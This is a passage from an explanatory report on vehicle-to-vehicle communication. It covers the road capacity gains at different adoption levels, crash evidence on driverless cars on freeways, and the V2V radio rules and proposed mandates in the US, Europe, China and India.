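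V2V has a stronger case when the aim is to fit more traffic onto the road. US DOT's *Sensors in vehicles can improve highway capacity by 43 percent* (2015) summarises a theoretical study of safe following distances. The calculated safe gap was 30.6 metres for human drivers, 19.9 metres for vehicles with sensors and 5 metres when all vehicles communicate, because they can then agree on how hard to brake instead of assuming the worst case. The estimated increase in road capacity was 43% with sensors alone and 273% with communication as well.

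Most of that gain disappears when few cars are equipped. If 30% of cars are equipped, only 9% of neighbouring pairs could use the 5-metre gap. If all other pairs kept 19.9 metres, capacity would be only about 6% higher than with sensors alone. A 5-metre gap also gives no protection if the car ahead hits something and stops much faster than its brakes would allow.

V2V is not necessary to avoid hitting the hidden stopped car on a dry motorway, because a headway of about a second and a half is usually enough. On wet roads, the alternatives take much more time or capacity, so V2V would be worth having if enough vehicles had it. Even V2V cannot guarantee that a car will avoid every crash, because some hazards will never transmit.

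### Automated vehicles on freeways

V2V is not necessary to drive on a freeway, since some automated vehicles already do so without relying on it. Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025. Aurora began hauling freight in driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, though it soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. It is harder to establish whether these vehicles crash less often on freeways than human drivers do.

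The best independent figure for Waymo comes from IIHS, the insurers' institute that tests emergency braking. Walford (2026), in *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans*, reports that Waymo's driverless cars in four cities had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The study used company crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. People fail to report about half of all crashes, while companies report nearly all of theirs, so the researchers used damage and injuries to judge which crashes to count, and the 68% figure depends partly on those judgements.

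It is also weak evidence about freeways, because the reports predate Waymo's public freeway service and most of the miles were on city streets. A fleet can have a low overall crash rate despite a poor record on a small share of its miles. Suppose people crash equally often per mile on both kinds of road, and a fleet drives 5% of its miles on freeways. If the fleet had 73% fewer crashes per mile than people on city streets and 30% more on freeways, it would still have 68% fewer overall.

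Driverless trucks would provide better evidence, since they spend nearly all their miles on highways. But federal rules require companies to report crashes, not mileage, and Walford writes that Waymo is the only company that volunteers its driverless miles. Nobody can calculate the other companies' crash rates from the federal data. To estimate what V2V would add, researchers would also need to know how many crashes involved a hazard that was out of sight, and whether that hazard could have sent a message.

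### Rules and deployment

The United States came close to requiring V2V. In January 2017, NHTSA proposed requiring it in every new light vehicle, using dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), a radio technology related to Wi-Fi. Most organisations that commented supported a requirement, but most individuals who commented were worried about hacking, privacy or the health effects of radio waves.

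The plan depended on a radio band around 5.9 gigahertz that was reserved for road transport. In November 2020, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave the lower 45 megahertz of the band to unlicensed uses such as Wi-Fi and left 30 for vehicles. It also decided to replace DSRC with cellular vehicle-to-everything (C-V2X), which comes from mobile phone technology but can send messages between vehicles without a phone mast. NHTSA withdrew its proposal in November 2023. In its Federal Register notice, it cited the new technology and the smaller band as reasons, but also wrote that V2V holds "tremendous promise".

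The FCC adopted final technical rules for C-V2X in November 2024. The industry group ITS America welcomed them in *FCC Releases Second 5.9GHZ Report and Order* (2024) because road agencies and companies would no longer need temporary waivers. The rules took effect in February 2025, and the last DSRC licences expire on 14 December 2026, according to the FCC (2024). Fitzgerald and Harper explain that the commission refused to reimburse licence holders for switching. As of late 2026, the United States has rules for V2V radios, but NHTSA has not revived its plan to require them in new cars.

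范 reports that Europe has moved from supporting only DSRC radio to letting carmakers choose, and that Audi, BMW, Mercedes and Volkswagen have picked C-V2X for the future. Mixing the two technologies limits which cars can communicate, because the two kinds of radio can't decode each other's messages even in the same band. If 30% of cars had V2V, split evenly between the two kinds, an equipped car could receive messages from only 15% of other cars, and only 4.5% of random pairs could communicate.

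China is closer to a requirement. A draft national standard from July 2026 would make C-V2X compulsory in new commercial buses and trucks 25 months after it takes effect. An anonymous industry source told 范 that work had also begun on a mandatory standard for vehicles more generally, with dozens of organisations taking part. The 2027 edition of China's new-car safety ratings tightens three V2V tests and adds three more, so carmakers will have a reason to fit the equipment before any law requires it. The tests cover situations such as a high-speed rear-end collision and a crossing vehicle that is out of sight.

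India has proposed the broadest requirement. A draft rule from August 2026 would require V2V in all new cars, commercial vehicles and two-wheelers from 1 October 2028 (Autocar India, *MoRTH proposes mandatory V2V communication systems from October 2028*, 2026). Vehicles that already come with V2V would have to meet the national standard a year earlier (IANS, *Centre proposes smart safety system for vehicles to prevent collisions*, 2026).
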